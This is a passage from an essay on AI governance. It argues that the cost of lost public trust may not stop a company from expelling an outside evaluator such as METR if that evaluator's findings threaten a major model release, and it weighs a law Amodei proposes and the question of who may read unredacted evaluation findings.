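The prospect of losing public trust deters a company from expelling an evaluator only up to a point. Suppose that expelling METR would cost a company $100 million in lost trust. The company would tolerate a report that cost it $10 million, and even twenty such reports over the years, but it might not tolerate one that would delay a model worth $5 billion. The criticism that Anthropic has tolerated so far concerned the quality of a survey and the wording of an estimate. Nobody knows how Anthropic or any other company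 would treat an evaluator whose finding threatened a major release, so the evaluator has to decide how hard to press without knowing.

A law of the kind Amodei proposes would stop companies from withdrawing an evaluator's access if it took that decision out of their hands. It would do less to reduce the pressure METR described at OpenAI if companies could still choose among evaluators, since each evaluator would want to be chosen again. The law would also have to specify who may read the unredacted findings. Anthropic currently decides that for itself, and in the week after Amodei's essay appeared, it was still refusing to let the House of Commons read them.
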